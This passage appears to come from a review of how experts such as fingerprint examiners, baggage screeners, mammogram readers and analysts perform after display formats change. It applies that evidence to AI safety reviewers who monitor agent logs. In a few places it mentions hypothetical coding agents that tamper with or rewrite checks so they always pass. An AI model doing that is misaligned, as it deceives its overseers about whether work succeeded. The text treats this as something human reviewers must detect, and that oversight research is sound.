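Examiners also remain skilled when their task changes in larger ways than inverting the prints. Searston and Tangen (2017), in *Expertise with unfamiliar objects is flexible to changes in task*, asked 16 examiners and 16 students to find the odd one out among forty prints shown at once, either a loop among whorls or a whorl among loops (two common ridge patterns). The examiners found it 92% of the time and the students 32%. Another 16 examiners and 16 students saw pairs of prints for 0.4 seconds. On a sensitivity scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the examiners scored 0.78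 and the students 0.72.

Both experiments also tested inverted faces, which are unfamiliar to nearly everyone. Asked to find a man among women or a woman among men, the examiners were right 74% of the time and the students 61%. That difference could be due to chance (p = .075), and the examiners took almost twice as long. With the brief pairs, the two groups scored 0.59 and 0.57. Searston and Tangen conclude that fingerprint expertise carries over to new tasks but not to a new class of object.

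The experiment with brief pairs only weakly supports the second half of that conclusion. The examiners' lead was 0.06 with prints and 0.02 with faces, and the difference between the two was not significant (p = .264).

In a larger study, *Jack of all trades, master of one*, Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2024) found that some of the skill carries over to other kinds of comparison. They gave side-by-side comparison tasks to 42 fingerprint examiners and 93 novices, among others. The examiners' average d′ was higher for upright faces (1.95 against 1.65), cartridge cases from guns (3.14 against 2.31) and a set of invented objects (2.29 against 1.41). Their lead was by far the largest with fingerprints (2.91 against 0.38). People who are already good at visual comparison may be more likely to become examiners, so training may not explain the whole advantage.

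For an AI safety reviewer, moving from logs to interpretability displays changes the content of the evidence, much as switching from prints to faces does for a fingerprint examiner. A new log viewer changes only how the evidence is presented, so it is closer to the array of forty prints. These studies suggest that much of a reviewer's skill would carry over to a new viewer, though none of them measured how much worse examiners performed than in their ordinary work.

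### Whole prints and small details

Inversion may also have had little effect because examiners may work mainly from small details, which look much the same at any angle once found, whereas people see a face as a whole, and turning it upside down disrupts this.

*Holistic processing of fingerprints by expert forensic examiners* (Vogelsang, Palmeri and Busey, 2017) used a method from face research to test whether people process a fingerprint as a whole. Participants saw an artificial print for 0.8 seconds and, half a second later, another print. They had to say whether one half had changed while ignoring the other. Someone who sees the print as a whole can't fully ignore the other half, so it should interfere with their answers, but less so when the two halves are misaligned.

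The evidence for this pattern was weak with upright prints. The effect was barely significant among the 14 examiners (p = .044), disappeared when the researchers left out slow responses, and didn't differ reliably between examiners and novices. In a second experiment with new participants, inverted prints produced a stronger effect, which is the opposite of what usually happens with faces. Vogelsang and colleagues have no clear explanation, but they suggest that examiners may take in the whole print while deciding which way to turn it, and then concentrate on details.

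Their results also count somewhat against the memory explanation. People had to remember the first print, yet those who saw inverted prints didn't do detectably worse than those who saw upright ones. But different people saw each orientation, so the comparison is even less precise than Thompson and Tangen's.

Examiners know a lot about the overall pattern of a print. In *Beyond minutiae* (Searston, Thompson and colleagues, 2025), examiners were better than novices at choosing which of seven fragments filled a hole in a print. They can use this knowledge without seeing prints the way people see faces.

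Radiology provides better evidence for the importance of details. In *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, Bilalić, Grottenthaler and colleagues (2022) showed 16 radiologists chest X-rays for up to half a second. The radiologists were worse at spotting abnormal X-rays when the images were upside down. In a second task, a star marked the exact place to judge just before the X-ray appeared, and orientation made no detectable difference. Neither task involved comparing two images, so knowing where to look may have been enough to prevent inversion from impairing the radiologists' judgments. However, the marked abnormalities were simple, and more complicated ones might have been harder to recognise upside down.

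Professional face examiners learn to compare faces feature by feature. According to *Selecting police super-recognisers*, inversion impairs them less than it impairs students. Searston and Tangen point out that this difference didn't appear when examiners were compared with other professionals, so it may have little to do with the training.

### Putting a reference case next to the evidence

If Thompson and Tangen are right about memory, a reviewer who moves to a new log viewer should lose less accuracy when a reference case is shown beside the log. For the coding agent that tampered with a check, the reference might be a run in which another agent fixed a similar bug honestly. The reference would have to be in the new format too, because Thompson and Tangen always inverted both prints, and a reviewer comparing a branching tree with an old-style list would have to translate between them.

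Researchers could test this by varying the help reviewers get in the crossed design. Some reviewers would have the reference next to the log, some would study it beforehand and then work without it, and some would have no reference. The first two groups should get equal time with the reference, to avoid the problem in Estudillo and Wong's experiment. Because of the X-ray result, it would also be worth adding a fourth group who see no reference but have the relevant step marked.

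A reference case should be judged mainly by how much it reduces the drop in reviewers' scores when they switch from the old viewer to the new one. It might raise everyone's scores equally in both viewers, which would be useful but wouldn't reduce that drop. It could also change reviewers' threshold for flagging a log, for example if they started flagging every log that looked different from the honest run.

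Reference cases will probably help reviewers less than they help fingerprint examiners. An examiner's task is to compare two prints and decide whether they came from the same finger. A reviewer has to decide whether an agent did something dangerous, and no single reference log can settle that, because two agents can tamper with a check in very different ways. Reference cases may be most worth trying where the reviewer already has to compare two things. For example, if an agent rewrote a check at step 14, the log viewer could show the original and rewritten versions side by side. Even someone new to the viewer would then have a good chance of noticing that the rewritten check always passes.

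## Airport screeners moving from flat to three-dimensional images

The bridge and fingerprint studies compared experts with beginners, and none included a second group of professionals trained on the other format. Airports have created such a group by accident, because some replaced flat X-ray pictures of luggage with three-dimensional scans while others kept their older machines.

These screeners check suitcases that travel in the aircraft's hold. A machine scans every suitcase and marks anything that could be explosive. A screener then looks at images of the marked suitcases and decides whether each one contains a bomb. Older 2D systems show a suitcase from two fixed angles. Newer 3D systems use computed tomography, as hospital CT scanners do, and let the screener rotate the image or look through it slice by slice.

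### A crossed design with working screeners

In *Detecting Bombs in X-Ray Images of Hold Baggage* (2019), Hättenschwiler, Mendes and Schwaninger tested 84 professional screeners from two international airports. Half used 2D images at work and half used 3D. The researchers randomly assigned the screeners in each half to a test with either 2D or 3D images, which gave four groups of 19 to 23. Everyone judged the same 256 suitcases, half of which contained a bomb.

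Across both groups of screeners, average detection sensitivity (d′) was 1.80 with 2D images and 1.97 with 3D images, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .065). Across both image types, the 2D screeners averaged 1.72 and the 3D screeners 2.05, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .002). All four averages are adjusted for age and experience with 2D images.

The first difference reflects which images are easier and the second reflects which screeners are better, so neither measures familiarity cost. If f is again the familiarity cost and h is the advantage of 3D images for everyone, the 2D screeners should gain h − f from 3D images, and the 3D screeners should gain h + f. The gap between those gains, 2f, is called an interaction, and here it wasn't statistically significant.

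A rough calculation from the published statistics puts the standard error of f at about 0.09, so the study had about an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.25 from unfamiliarity. That is close to what experienced radiologists lost when they saw mammograms upside down. The study would almost certainly have detected a loss as large as the 0.48 in the invented example of a crossed design.

The move from flat to three-dimensional images isn't strictly a format shift, because nobody could rebuild a 3D scan from two flat pictures, but the missing information affects h and not f.

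### What the study could have missed

That calculation assumes that each group was unfamiliar with the other's images, but the 3D screeners had worked with 2D images for an average of seven years and with 3D images for only 19 months. If going back to 2D didn't hurt their performance, then only the 2D screeners lost f, and the interaction is f instead of 2f. The loss would then have to be about 0.5 for the study to have had an 80% chance of detecting it. For a screener with no bias toward reporting a bomb or reporting none, a loss of that size means catching about 76% of bombs instead of 83%.

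Everyone had also practised two weeks before the main test, when they tried both simulators and judged 64 images of each kind, which took less than 40 minutes in total. They judged ten more practice images on the day of the test. Unfamiliarity with the images could have greatly reduced performance at first, but that effect could have disappeared with practice. Scores from the first session might have revealed it, but the paper doesn't report them. The study therefore measures only the effect that remained after a short introduction.

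The task may also have made the change of format easier, because the machine's marks showed screeners where to look. The 3D system coloured objects red, and the researchers placed red frames around the same objects in the 2D images. Radiologists were similarly unaffected by upside-down X-rays when a star marked the place to judge. So the result applies best to a reviewer who receives a log with the suspicious messages already flagged. A reviewer who has to find those messages in an unfamiliar viewer might do worse.

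With 2D images, the 3D screeners flagged more harmless suitcases than the 2D screeners did, but with 3D images the two groups flagged equally many. A more cautious policy at one airport would probably have caused a difference with both kinds of image. Perhaps going back to the older format lowered the 3D screeners' threshold for raising an alarm.

This also matters for the d′ scores, because d′ in baggage screening depends on the threshold. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, analysed an experiment in which 31 screeners first inspected bags normally and then, as instructed, flagged more of them. Their d′ fell, probably because some prohibited items are much harder to see than others, so suspicion varies more among bags that contain one than among harmless bags.

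Sterchi and colleagues recommend calculating a second measure as well, dₐ, which allows for this:

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here s is the spread of screeners' suspicion for harmless bags divided by the spread for bags with a prohibited item. If s is 1, dₐ equals d′. In baggage screening, s is about 0.5. Suppose a screener with 80% hits and 10% false alarms starts flagging more bags and moves to 89% hits and 30% false alarms. Their d′ falls from 2.12 to 1.75, which looks like a serious loss of skill, but dₐ stays at 1.88.

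In the study of 84 screeners, the extra false alarms would therefore have made the 3D screeners look worse on 2D images than they were. That would exaggerate any drop in performance caused by the unfamiliar format, so it can't explain why no significant drop appeared.

### Extra time with the new images

Screeners had up to 90 seconds for each suitcase, and they used more time when the images were 3D. These are the average times for harmless suitcases, which are nearly all of what screeners see at work:

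| | 2D images | 3D images |
|---|---|---|
| 2D screeners | 8 s | 12 s |
| 3D screeners | 11 s | 13 s |

The 2D screeners took 4 seconds longer with 3D images, and the 3D screeners took 2 seconds longer. By the same calculation as before, an unfamiliar format added about 1 second, and the rotating and slicing that anyone must do with 3D images added about 3. The 1 second is very uncertain because the times are rounded and this interaction wasn't significant either. For suitcases with a bomb, 3D images added about 4 seconds for the 2D screeners and 3 for the 3D screeners.

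*Time on Task Effects during Interactive Visual Search* also found that its 695 participants were more accurate but slower when they used simulated displays that they could rotate. They got faster as the experiments went on, but there was no evidence that they sped up more with the rotatable display than with two fixed views. Brief practice may therefore not remove the extra time.

Airports can let screeners spend longer on each 3D image because 3D machines flag fewer harmless suitcases. According to figures that Hättenschwiler and colleagues cite, 2D machines wrongly flag at least 35% of them and 3D machines flag 15%. At 1,500 suitcases an hour, screeners would have to check 225 with 3D machines instead of at least 525 with 2D. Even at 12 seconds per suitcase, the 3D checks would take about 45 minutes of work, compared with 70 minutes for the 2D checks at 8 seconds each.

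An AI safety team that changes its log viewer gets no such reduction. If every log takes 50% longer, as harmless suitcases did for the 2D screeners, the team will read a third fewer logs in the same hours. It might judge each log as accurately as before, but it would miss whatever was in the logs it didn't open. If it tried to keep its old pace, its accuracy could also fall, as it did when fingerprint examiners had only two seconds. We can't learn from the screening study whether this would happen, because nobody in it had to hurry.

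### Practice with a richer display

The 3D screeners did better than the 2D screeners even with 2D images, although the 2D screeners had more experience with 2D images (an average of eleven and a half years). Hättenschwiler and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that working with 3D images gave people a fuller mental picture of what a bomb looks like, which also helped them with flat images. If so, working in a new format could improve a reviewer's work in the old one.

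They base this partly on laboratory research in which people who saw objects in 3D formed richer memories of them. They also argue that differences in ability or training are unlikely to explain the 2D screeners' lower scores, because those screeners' employer selected staff with demanding visual tests and both groups trained under the same European rules.

This is still weak evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned people to test images but couldn't randomly assign them to years of experience. The two groups used different systems at work, and their average ages differed by eight years. The researchers adjusted for age, but they couldn't adjust for unmeasured differences in management or training quality. Both groups' training met the same legal minimum, but its quality could still have differed.

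The 3D screeners may also have been more patient. With 2D images, they spent 3 seconds longer on harmless suitcases than the 2D screeners did. Hättenschwiler and colleagues consider this an unlikely explanation for the higher scores, because slower screeners weren't significantly more accurate within any of the four groups. But each group had only about 20 people, and time spent on harmless suitcases correlated positively with d′ in all four, from 0.16 to 0.28. Pooling the groups gives a p-value of roughly .07, so patience could easily account for part of the difference in scores.

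A proper test would randomly assign some 2D screeners to work with 3D images for several months, then test all the screeners on 2D images. A similar experiment with AI safety reviewers would be easier to organise. Half of a team could use a diagram such as VibeTrace for a few weeks while the other half kept using the plain text log, and then everyone could judge new cases in plain text.

### The same comparison with equal image quality

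The 3D images in the 2019 study were less sharp than the 2D ones. They couldn't show a thin wire behind 7.9 millimetres of aluminium, for example. The poorer picture may have partly offset the benefit of rotating the image of a suitcase.

Latscha, Merks and colleagues (2025) removed this problem in *Detecting bombs in hold baggage* by using the same image quality for 2D and 3D. They randomly assigned 51 professional screeners to one format or the other. The 3D group had a higher hit rate and higher sensitivity (d′ and dₐ), so a change of threshold probably doesn't explain the gain. None of the screeners had worked with 3D hold baggage images before, and they received only a limited introduction, according to *Science & Security Issue 35* (2026), a newsletter from CASRA, a Swiss research centre that sells training software for screeners. 3D images were especially valuable for cluttered suitcases,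 and the extra time they took was statistically significant only for cluttered suitcases without a bomb.

The new images helped these screeners more than any unfamiliarity hurt them, so h − f was greater than zero. But the study had no group trained on 3D images, so it can't show whether f was zero or positive but smaller than h. Latscha and colleagues mention earlier studies in which novices also benefited from 3D images of equal quality. The novices' gain is an estimate of h, but those studies used cabin baggage, where people look for several kinds of weapon, so we can't subtract one result from the other.

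Two older experiments with simpler displays gave conflicting results on whether brief practice is enough. *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used* (Mendes, Schwaninger and Michel, 2013) tested a machine that showed five views of a bag in sequence. Eighty certified screeners had about 20 minutes to try the console. Those who used the five views detected prohibited items slightly better than those who saw a single view.

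In the other experiment, *'Real' baggage inspection*, apparently from the late 1990s, 60 airport inspectors turned a knob to see up to 17 views of each suitcase. The extra views made them slower but not significantly more accurate. One explanation the chapter offers is that extensive training with single images had left the inspectors unable to use the new depth cues, and some of their complaints suggested that they were still judging from one view. If so, familiarity with the old format led them to ignore information in the new one.

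The inspectors could barely do the task. They called about 45% of the suitcases with bombs unsafe, but also about 35% of the harmless ones, a d′ of about 0.26. Most of them weren't used to colour images either. Because they were so close to guessing, it is hard to tell whether they failed to use the extra views or the views contained nothing they could have used.

### Whether screeners need retraining

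Hättenschwiler and colleagues conclude that 2D screeners don't need extensive and specific training to do as well with 3D images as they do with 2D. Isenschmid, Hättenschwiler and colleagues (2019) concluded the same in *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage*, after again finding no difference in d′. The evidence supports this fairly well for hold baggage, provided that screeners get a short introduction and more time for each suitcase.

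Screeners can match their old performance without getting the most out of 3D images. Isenschmid and colleagues also had screeners follow a set procedure for inspecting 3D images. This raised d′ above its level with either 2D images or ordinary use of 3D, but it took longer and changed the screeners' threshold. Similarly, a reviewer who performs as well as ever with a new log viewer may still be missing much of its benefit, and comparing their scores before and after the change wouldn't show that.

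People who manage the change at airports are more cautious. In Future Airport's *What will change for security operators when their airports switch from 2D*, CASRA's director, Diana Hardmeier, said that screeners must learn "a completely new way" of handling X-ray images, and recommended a phased introduction. CASRA has a commercial reason to recommend training. Its chairman, Adrian Schwaninger, also co-wrote the studies that found extensive training unnecessary, a finding that is more credible because it runs against CASRA's interest. Still, nearly all the evidence on professional screeners comes from his research group, so an independent replication would be valuable.

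Average performance can also stay steady while individual screeners get better or worse. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 23* (2020) describes a study of 2D screeners who had no experience with 3D images. Those with good visual memory, quick perception and skill at mentally rotating objects tended to do well with 2D images. With 3D images, only the ability to picture a three-dimensional object was related to performance. The newsletter gives no figures, and a correlation that is significant for only one kind of image may not really differ between the two. If the correlations do differ, some of the best 2D screeners could become average after the change while others improved. An AI safety team that changed its viewer would need to compare each reviewer's scores before and after, using enough cases to distinguish a real decline from chance.

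## Mammogram readers moving from film to digital images

The baggage screeners practised with the new images before their main test, so those experiments could have missed a drop in performance during the first weeks. Breast screening programmes kept records from the first day of their switch from X-ray film to digital images. Many countries began this switch in the early 2000s, and all their mammogram readers changed over within a few years.

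Nobody ran these changes as experiments, though. Digital machines also produce images with higher contrast and clearer specks of calcium, so the information available to readers changed along with the format.

### How screening programmes count their mistakes

The Dutch programme invites women aged 50 to 74 for a mammogram every two years, and two readers judge each image independently. If the image looks suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for more tests. A cancer found by those tests is called screen-detected and counts as a hit in signal detection terms. A recall that finds no cancer is a false alarm.

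An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. Interval cancers are the closest thing screening programmes have to a record of missed cancers, but even perfect readers would have some, because some cancers weren't visible on the mammogram or hadn't started growing when it was taken.

Programmes also distinguish invasive cancer from ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that are still inside the milk ducts. Some DCIS would never cause harm, so finding more of it isn't always a benefit.

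### More recalls and more cancers in the Netherlands

Sankatsing, Fracheboud and colleagues (2018), in *Detection and interval cancer rates during the transition from screen-film to digital*, analysed 7.3 million Dutch screens from 2004 to 2011. Digital images made up a few per cent of screens at the start and all of them from June 2010. These are the rates per 1,000 screens:

| | 2004 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
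| Recalls | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| Screen-detected cancers | 5.13 | 6.34 |
| Interval cancers | 2.16 | 2.13 |

There is no sign of a lasting loss here, but the programme also recalled many more women, and readers can find more cancers by lowering their response threshold. More than a third of recalls in 2004 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with only about one in six of the 7.4 extra recalls per 1,000 in 2011. A lower threshold would have that effect, because the extra women recalled would have less suspicious mammograms.

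Between 2004 and 2011, the share of cancers found at screening rose from 70.0% to 74.4%, and the false-alarm rate rose from 0.9% to 1.5%. If the first figure is treated as a hit rate, d′ fell from about 2.9 to 2.8. If suspicion varies twice as much among women with cancer as among healthy women, as it does for bags with and without prohibited items, dₐ rose from 2.16 to 2.20. Both changes are tiny, so a lower threshold could explain nearly all of the rise in the two rates.

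The Dutch had changed their recall policy. Recalls doubled from 0.9% of screens in 2000 to 1.8% in 2007, when only 7% of screens were digital. The share of repeat screens with a second view of each breast also rose, from about half to over 90%, which gave readers more to see on both film and digital images.

Van Luijt, Fracheboud and colleagues (2013), in *Nation-wide data on screening performance during the transition to digital mammography*, compared screens that the same radiologists had read in both formats. The radiologists recalled 2.0% of women with digital images and 1.6% with film, and found 5.9 cancers per 1,000 with digital and 5.1 with film. Most of the digital screens came later, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the images themselves, and not only policy, led readers to recall more women. The digital images may have shown more real cancers, more harmless features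 that looked like cancer, or both.

Interval cancers didn't fall, although better images and a lower threshold should both have reduced them. Sankatsing and colleagues think breast cancer may have been getting more common, which would have hidden a reduction. Some of the extra cancers detected may also have been ones that would never have caused symptoms, since detection of DCIS rose from 0.73 to 1.24 per 1,000.

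### False alarms in the first months

The Dutch pilot gives the best evidence that unfamiliarity mattered. Bluekens, Karssemeijer and colleagues (2010), in *Consequences of digital mammography in population-based breast cancer screening*, found that recalls peaked soon after digital images were introduced. Readers recalled women for harmless calcium specks and for "pseudolesions", normal tissue that looked like a tumour. Recalls then fell, but settled at a higher level than with film. Bluekens and colleagues attribute the peak to inexperience and recommend training.

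Van Luijt and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. The share of digital recalls that turned out to be cancer rose from 18.4% in 2004 to 32.5% in 2010. The policy and the number of views also changed in those years, so learning probably explains only part of the improvement.

These are extra false alarms, which cause worry and unnecessary tests. The most detailed analysis of whether readers also missed more cancers comes from Australia.

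### The dip in New South Wales

In *The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography*, Farber, Houssami and colleagues (2025) studied 2.7 million screens from 2002 to 2016. In a simple comparison, digital had 6.11 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 and film had 4.86. Most of the digital screens came years later, so anything else that changed over those years could have contributed to the difference.

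Farber and colleagues therefore used an interrupted time series. This method fits one straight line to the yearly rates before a change and another to the rates after it. If the change had no effect, the second line should continue the first. A jump between the lines at the time of the change is the immediate effect, and a difference in slope is a gradual one. The first line already includes slow trends, such as an ageing population, so they aren't mistaken for an effect of the new machines.

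For interval cancers, the film line starts at 2.52 per 1,000 in 2002 and rises by 0.01 a year, which would take it to about 2.6 in 2009. The digital line starts 0.75 higher and then falls. The main results, per 1,000 screens, are:

| | Yearly change before 2009 | Jump in 2009 | Yearly change after 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancers found at screening | +0.02 | −0.21 | +0.16 |
| DCIS found at screening | +0.03 | +0.28 | +0.01 |
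| Interval cancers | +0.01 | +0.75 | −0.13 |
| Recalls | +0.78 | +8.02 | −2.97 |

A lower recall threshold can't produce this pattern by itself. It would have increased both recalls and detection of invasive cancer, and reduced interval cancers. In New South Wales, readers recalled more women but found fewer invasive cancers, and interval cancers increased. This suggests a real loss of sensitivity, and the later recovery seems to reflect learning.

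### Whether unfamiliarity caused the dip

The fall in detection can explain less than a third of the rise in invasive interval cancers. If readers missed an extra 0.21 invasive cancers per 1,000, those misses could add at most about 0.21 per 1,000 to the interval cancers, but invasive interval cancers rose by 0.69 per 1,000.

The choice of screens is one possible explanation for the rise in the interval cancer rate. Farber and colleagues left out about 920,000 screens from an intermediate technology called computed radiography, and another 1.46 million because the follow-up was too short to count interval cancers. The number of screens included fell from 287,000 in 2002 to 130,000 in 2009. If the women who remained had a higher risk of cancer than those left out, the rate would have risen even if readers had not changed how they read mammograms.

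The dip in invasive detection is also small. Chance alone would typically move the rate by almost 0.2 per 1,000 in a year with 130,000 screens, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for the jumps. Even if the dip was real and unfamiliarity caused all of it, readers missed about one in twenty of the invasive cancers they would normally have found.

The speed of recovery is another problem. At the published rates, invasive detection recovered in just over a year and recalls in about three, but interval cancers took about six. Someone who reads thousands of mammograms a year shouldn't need six years to get used to a screen. (A straight line can't show whether most of the recovery came in the first few months, so this isn't conclusive.)

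The method also treats 2009 as a sudden break, although 16% of the included screens in 2008 were already digital and 16% in 2010 were still on film. Anything else that changed quickly around then would look like an effect of the new format. Farber and colleagues say the reason for the rise in interval cancers is unclear, and suggest that the fall in detection of invasive cancers may be one factor.

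A smaller Dutch study, *Interval breast cancer characteristics before, during and after the transition from screen-film* (Van Bommel, Weber and colleagues, 2017), looked for missed cancers directly. Two experienced radiologists reviewed the last mammogram read as clear for each of 442 women with interval cancer and decided whether the first readers should have seen the cancer. They judged that readers had missed 29.2% of the interval cancers that followed film screening, 22.0% of those that followed the first round of digital screening and 28.1% of those that followed the second.

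The figure was lowest for the first digital round, where it should have been highest if unfamiliarity had made readers overlook visible cancers. The difference between 29.2% and 22.0% could be chance, so this doesn't show that readers improved, but it is evidence against a large rise in misses, at least in the southern Netherlands.

### England and Greater Manchester

The English programme kept recalls almost constant, which makes its results easier to interpret. Blanks, Wallis and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Digital Mammography on Cancer Detection and Recall Rates*, analysed 11.3 million screening episodes from 80 screening units:

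| | 2009–2011 | 2011–2014 | 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of digital screens | 34.6% | 81.0% | 98.0% |
| Recalls | 3.81% | 3.98% | 3.88% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 7.30 | 7.75 | 7.93 |

A complete change from film to digital raised detection by an estimated 14%, from 6.95 to 7.95 per 1,000. Readers found more cancers without recalling more women, so a lower threshold can't explain the increase. The better images more than made up for any unfamiliarity, at least on average over several years. The recall rate could have stayed stable even if readers found the change difficult, because managers in English units closely monitor recall targets, and readers may have had to limit recalls when more of the new images looked suspicious.

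The benefit to patients is less certain. Detection of grade 3 invasive cancers, the most aggressive kind, didn't change, and Blanks and colleagues lacked complete data on interval cancers.

The relation between recalls and detection also helps to explain why the Dutch and Australian results differ. According to a model by the same team in the abstracts of the *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2018*, detection falls increasingly steeply as recalls at repeat screens drop below 2.6% of women. Above about 4%, almost all further recalls are false alarms, though some find less serious DCIS. Lowering the threshold for recall would therefore be expected to find many more cancers in the Netherlands, where readers recalled very few women, but very few more in New South Wales, where they already recalled about 5% at repeat screens.

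A national average can hide local differences. *Changes in recall rate, biopsy rate and cancer detection since the introduction* (Fyall, Boggis and colleagues, 2012) covers 62,599 mammograms from Greater Manchester, where the recall rate was 3.58% with film and 4.69% with digital. The abstract appears to swap the counts behind its two detection rates, as it gives 56 cancers in 9,155 screens for digital, but 9,155 is the number of film screens. With the counts corrected, readers found 6.70 cancers per 1,000 screens with digital and 6.12 with film. The difference isn't significant, but the study is too small to rule out a gain of 14%.

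Recalls in Manchester kept rising for two years after the switch to digital was complete. An effect of unfamiliarity should fade, so something else was probably responsible. Recalls also don't always rise with digital images. Radiologists in Florence who read both formats recalled 4.29% of women for suspicious findings with digital and 3.46% with film, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Digital boosts breast cancer detection recall rates Europe*, but *Digital Mammography Lowers Recall and Biopsy Rates* reports that recalls in Norway were lower with digital.

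### Comparing new images with old films

Readers normally compare a mammogram with the woman's previous one, because a shadow that hasn't changed for years is less worrying than a new one. For the first few years after a switch to digital, the earlier mammogram is usually on film. *Impact on film reading of moving from analogue to digital screening* (Babu, Gilchrist and Murray, 2014) reports a survey of readers in South East Scotland, the first Scottish unit to change. Eleven of the 13 replied. They all enjoyed digital reading, but they found comparison with old films problematic, and most would have liked more training.

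They also said they were recalling more women for calcium specks and were generally less confident about asymmetries and distorted tissue. Calcium specks are a common sign of DCIS, while invasive cancers more often show up as changes in soft tissue. So these readers' experience matches the pattern in New South Wales, where detection of DCIS rose sharply and detection of invasive cancer fell slightly. The survey covered only eleven people, but it suggests that a new format can make a reader better at interpreting one cue and worse at interpreting another.

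Recalls in the Scottish unit were highest at first, as they had been in the Dutch pilot. The usual explanation is that readers were still learning to read digital images, but having only old films for comparison could also have raised recalls. After one full round of digital screening, most women have an earlier digital image for comparison, so false alarms might fall even if the readers had learned nothing.

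Data on women having their first mammogram could separate the two explanations, because these women have no old film. But the New South Wales figures for them are inconsistent. Recalls reportedly rose by 31.0 per 1,000, false positives by 1.59 and cancers found by 0.28. False positives are recalls minus cancers found, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

An AI safety team that changes its log viewer would have the same trouble if its reviewers compared new logs with old ones. It could load the old logs into the new viewer before the switch. The southern Dutch units did something similar by scanning old films, which may partly explain why misses didn't rise there.

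### When the format and the image change together

A unit in Southern Derbyshire, England, came close to changing only the display. Until 2009, staff printed every mammogram, including the digital ones, and read the prints alongside the old films. Then they began reading on screen. In *Comparison of recall, biopsy, and cancer detection rates in the Southern Derbyshire*, Turnbull, Puri and colleagues (2012) found that the recall rate was 2.5% in both the three years before the change and the three years after. The cancer detection rate was 8.5 per 1,000 before and 8.54 after.

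This is decent evidence against a lasting effect of the display on recalls, but weaker evidence against one on detection. With about 128,500 screens in total, chance variation could hide a change in detection of around 1 per 1,000, which is as large as the whole benefit of digital in England. The average could also hide a brief loss, since a 20% fall in detection lasting three months would lower a three-year figure by less than 2%. The unit was also phasing in digital machines over the same period, so the images weren't quite the same before and after.

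National figures measure only the advantage of the new images (h) minus the loss from unfamiliarity (f), and in England this difference was positive. Timing helps somewhat to separate the two, since f should fade with practice and h should remain, but comparisons with old films also get easier with time.

The English units switched to digital at different times, so a researcher with monthly results could align them by each unit's switch date and compare them with results from units still on film in the same month. If results dipped after the switch in unit after unit, national policy or a change in cancer rates would be unlikely to explain it. Blanks and colleagues couldn't look for such a dip because they had only annual results and estimates of digital use.

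An AI safety team could run a cleaner comparison, because software can show exactly the same log in the old viewer and the new one. Reviewers could switch to the new viewer a few at a time, in random order. The team would also need an equivalent of interval cancers, such as dangerous behaviour discovered after a reviewer has passed the log.

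## Financial analysts reading the same figures in different statements

When breast screening moved from film to digital, the images changed along with the format. Company accounts allow a cleaner test of format because the same figure can appear in different statements, and researchers have run this test with professional analysts.

Net income is a company's reported profit. Under the US rules of the 1990s, if shares a company owned went up in value, the gain usually didn't count towards net income until the company sold them. Until then, it went into a separate category called other comprehensive income. Comprehensive income is the sum of the two.

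Companies could choose when a gain on shares reached net income by choosing when to sell them. Suppose a company's business earns $8 million a year, and it owns shares that rose by $3 million in earlier years. If it keeps the shares, it reports net income of $8 million. If it sells them and buys them back the next day, it reports $11 million (ignoring tax), although its owners are no richer. Comprehensive income is $8 million either way, because accountants subtract the $3 million from other comprehensive income when they add it to net income. The company can make a stagnant business appear to grow by selling a few shares each year, which is a form of earnings management.

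### Ninety-six analysts and one company

Hirst and Hopkins (1998), in *Comprehensive income reporting and analysts' valuation judgments*, tested whether analysts would recognize when a company raised its net income by selling investments that had gained value, and whether it mattered where the gains appeared in the financial statements. They asked 96 analysts and portfolio managers at investment firms to value the shares of a hypothetical maker of electronic measuring instruments. In half of the versions, the company kept its investments and its net income stayed at about $8 million. In the other half, it sold the investments and bought similar ones, so its net income grew by 11% a year to $10 million. Comprehensive income, total assets and debts were the same in both cases.

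One of the three layouts did not show comprehensive income separately. It included the profit from the sales in a line called "Interest and other financing costs, net", and an analyst could work out the rest from elsewhere in the accounts. The other two layouts added a short table that started with net income and showed each step to comprehensive income, including the gains from sales. One put this table in the statement of changes in equity, which also covers items such as dividends and share buybacks, and the other put it in a separate statement straight after the income statement.

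That makes six versions. UT Austin News' *Hirst Wins Research Award for Paper that Informed 2011 Accounting Standards Rule* (2011) could give the impression that every analyst evaluated all six, but each analyst saw only one, according to the longer account by Hirst and Hopkins (2000), in *Earnings*. These are the average valuations per share:

| Where the gains appeared | Company that timed its sales | Company that didn't sell | Gap |
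|---|---|---|---|
| Not shown separately | $15.78 | $11.25 | $4.53 |
| Statement of changes in equity | $14.81 | $12.49 | $2.32 |
| Separate statement | $13.40 | $12.57 | $0.83 |

The companies were economically identical, so the gap should have been zero. Researchers can therefore measure error without knowing what the shares were really worth.

With the least clear layout, analysts valued the company that timed its sales at an average of $15.78. That was almost as much as the $16.31 average that another 13 analysts gave a company whose net income had grown just as fast because it sold more products. The analysts who saw the timed sales didn't rate the quality of the company's reporting significantly lower than the others did. The 47 people in this first part of the research had worked as analysts for an average of 14 years.

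The separate statement cut the gap by $3.70, and its clearer layout seems to have done more than help analysts spot a trick. About a third of the reduction came from higher valuations of the company that hadn't sold anything, perhaps because analysts could now see the gains on the investments it still held.

The evidence that location matters is weaker than the table suggests. The gap was statistically significant with the statement of changes in equity (p = .034, apparently from a one-sided test) and not with the separate statement, but that doesn't show the two layouts differed. The gaps differ by $1.49, and a rough calculation from the published statistics puts the standard error of that difference at about $1.80, so it could easily be chance. The $3.70 improvement over the least clear layout is more convincing, with a standard error of about $1.70. However, the analysts who saw that layout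 took part in an earlier study and the rest joined later, so they weren't randomly assigned to it.

### Available and easy to process

Hirst and Hopkins think that experts use information only when it is easy to process as well as available. The analysts in the first part followed an average of 52 companies each and split their time between analysis and managing portfolios. They could have worked out the gains from the least clear accounts, but few people following that many companies would take the time.

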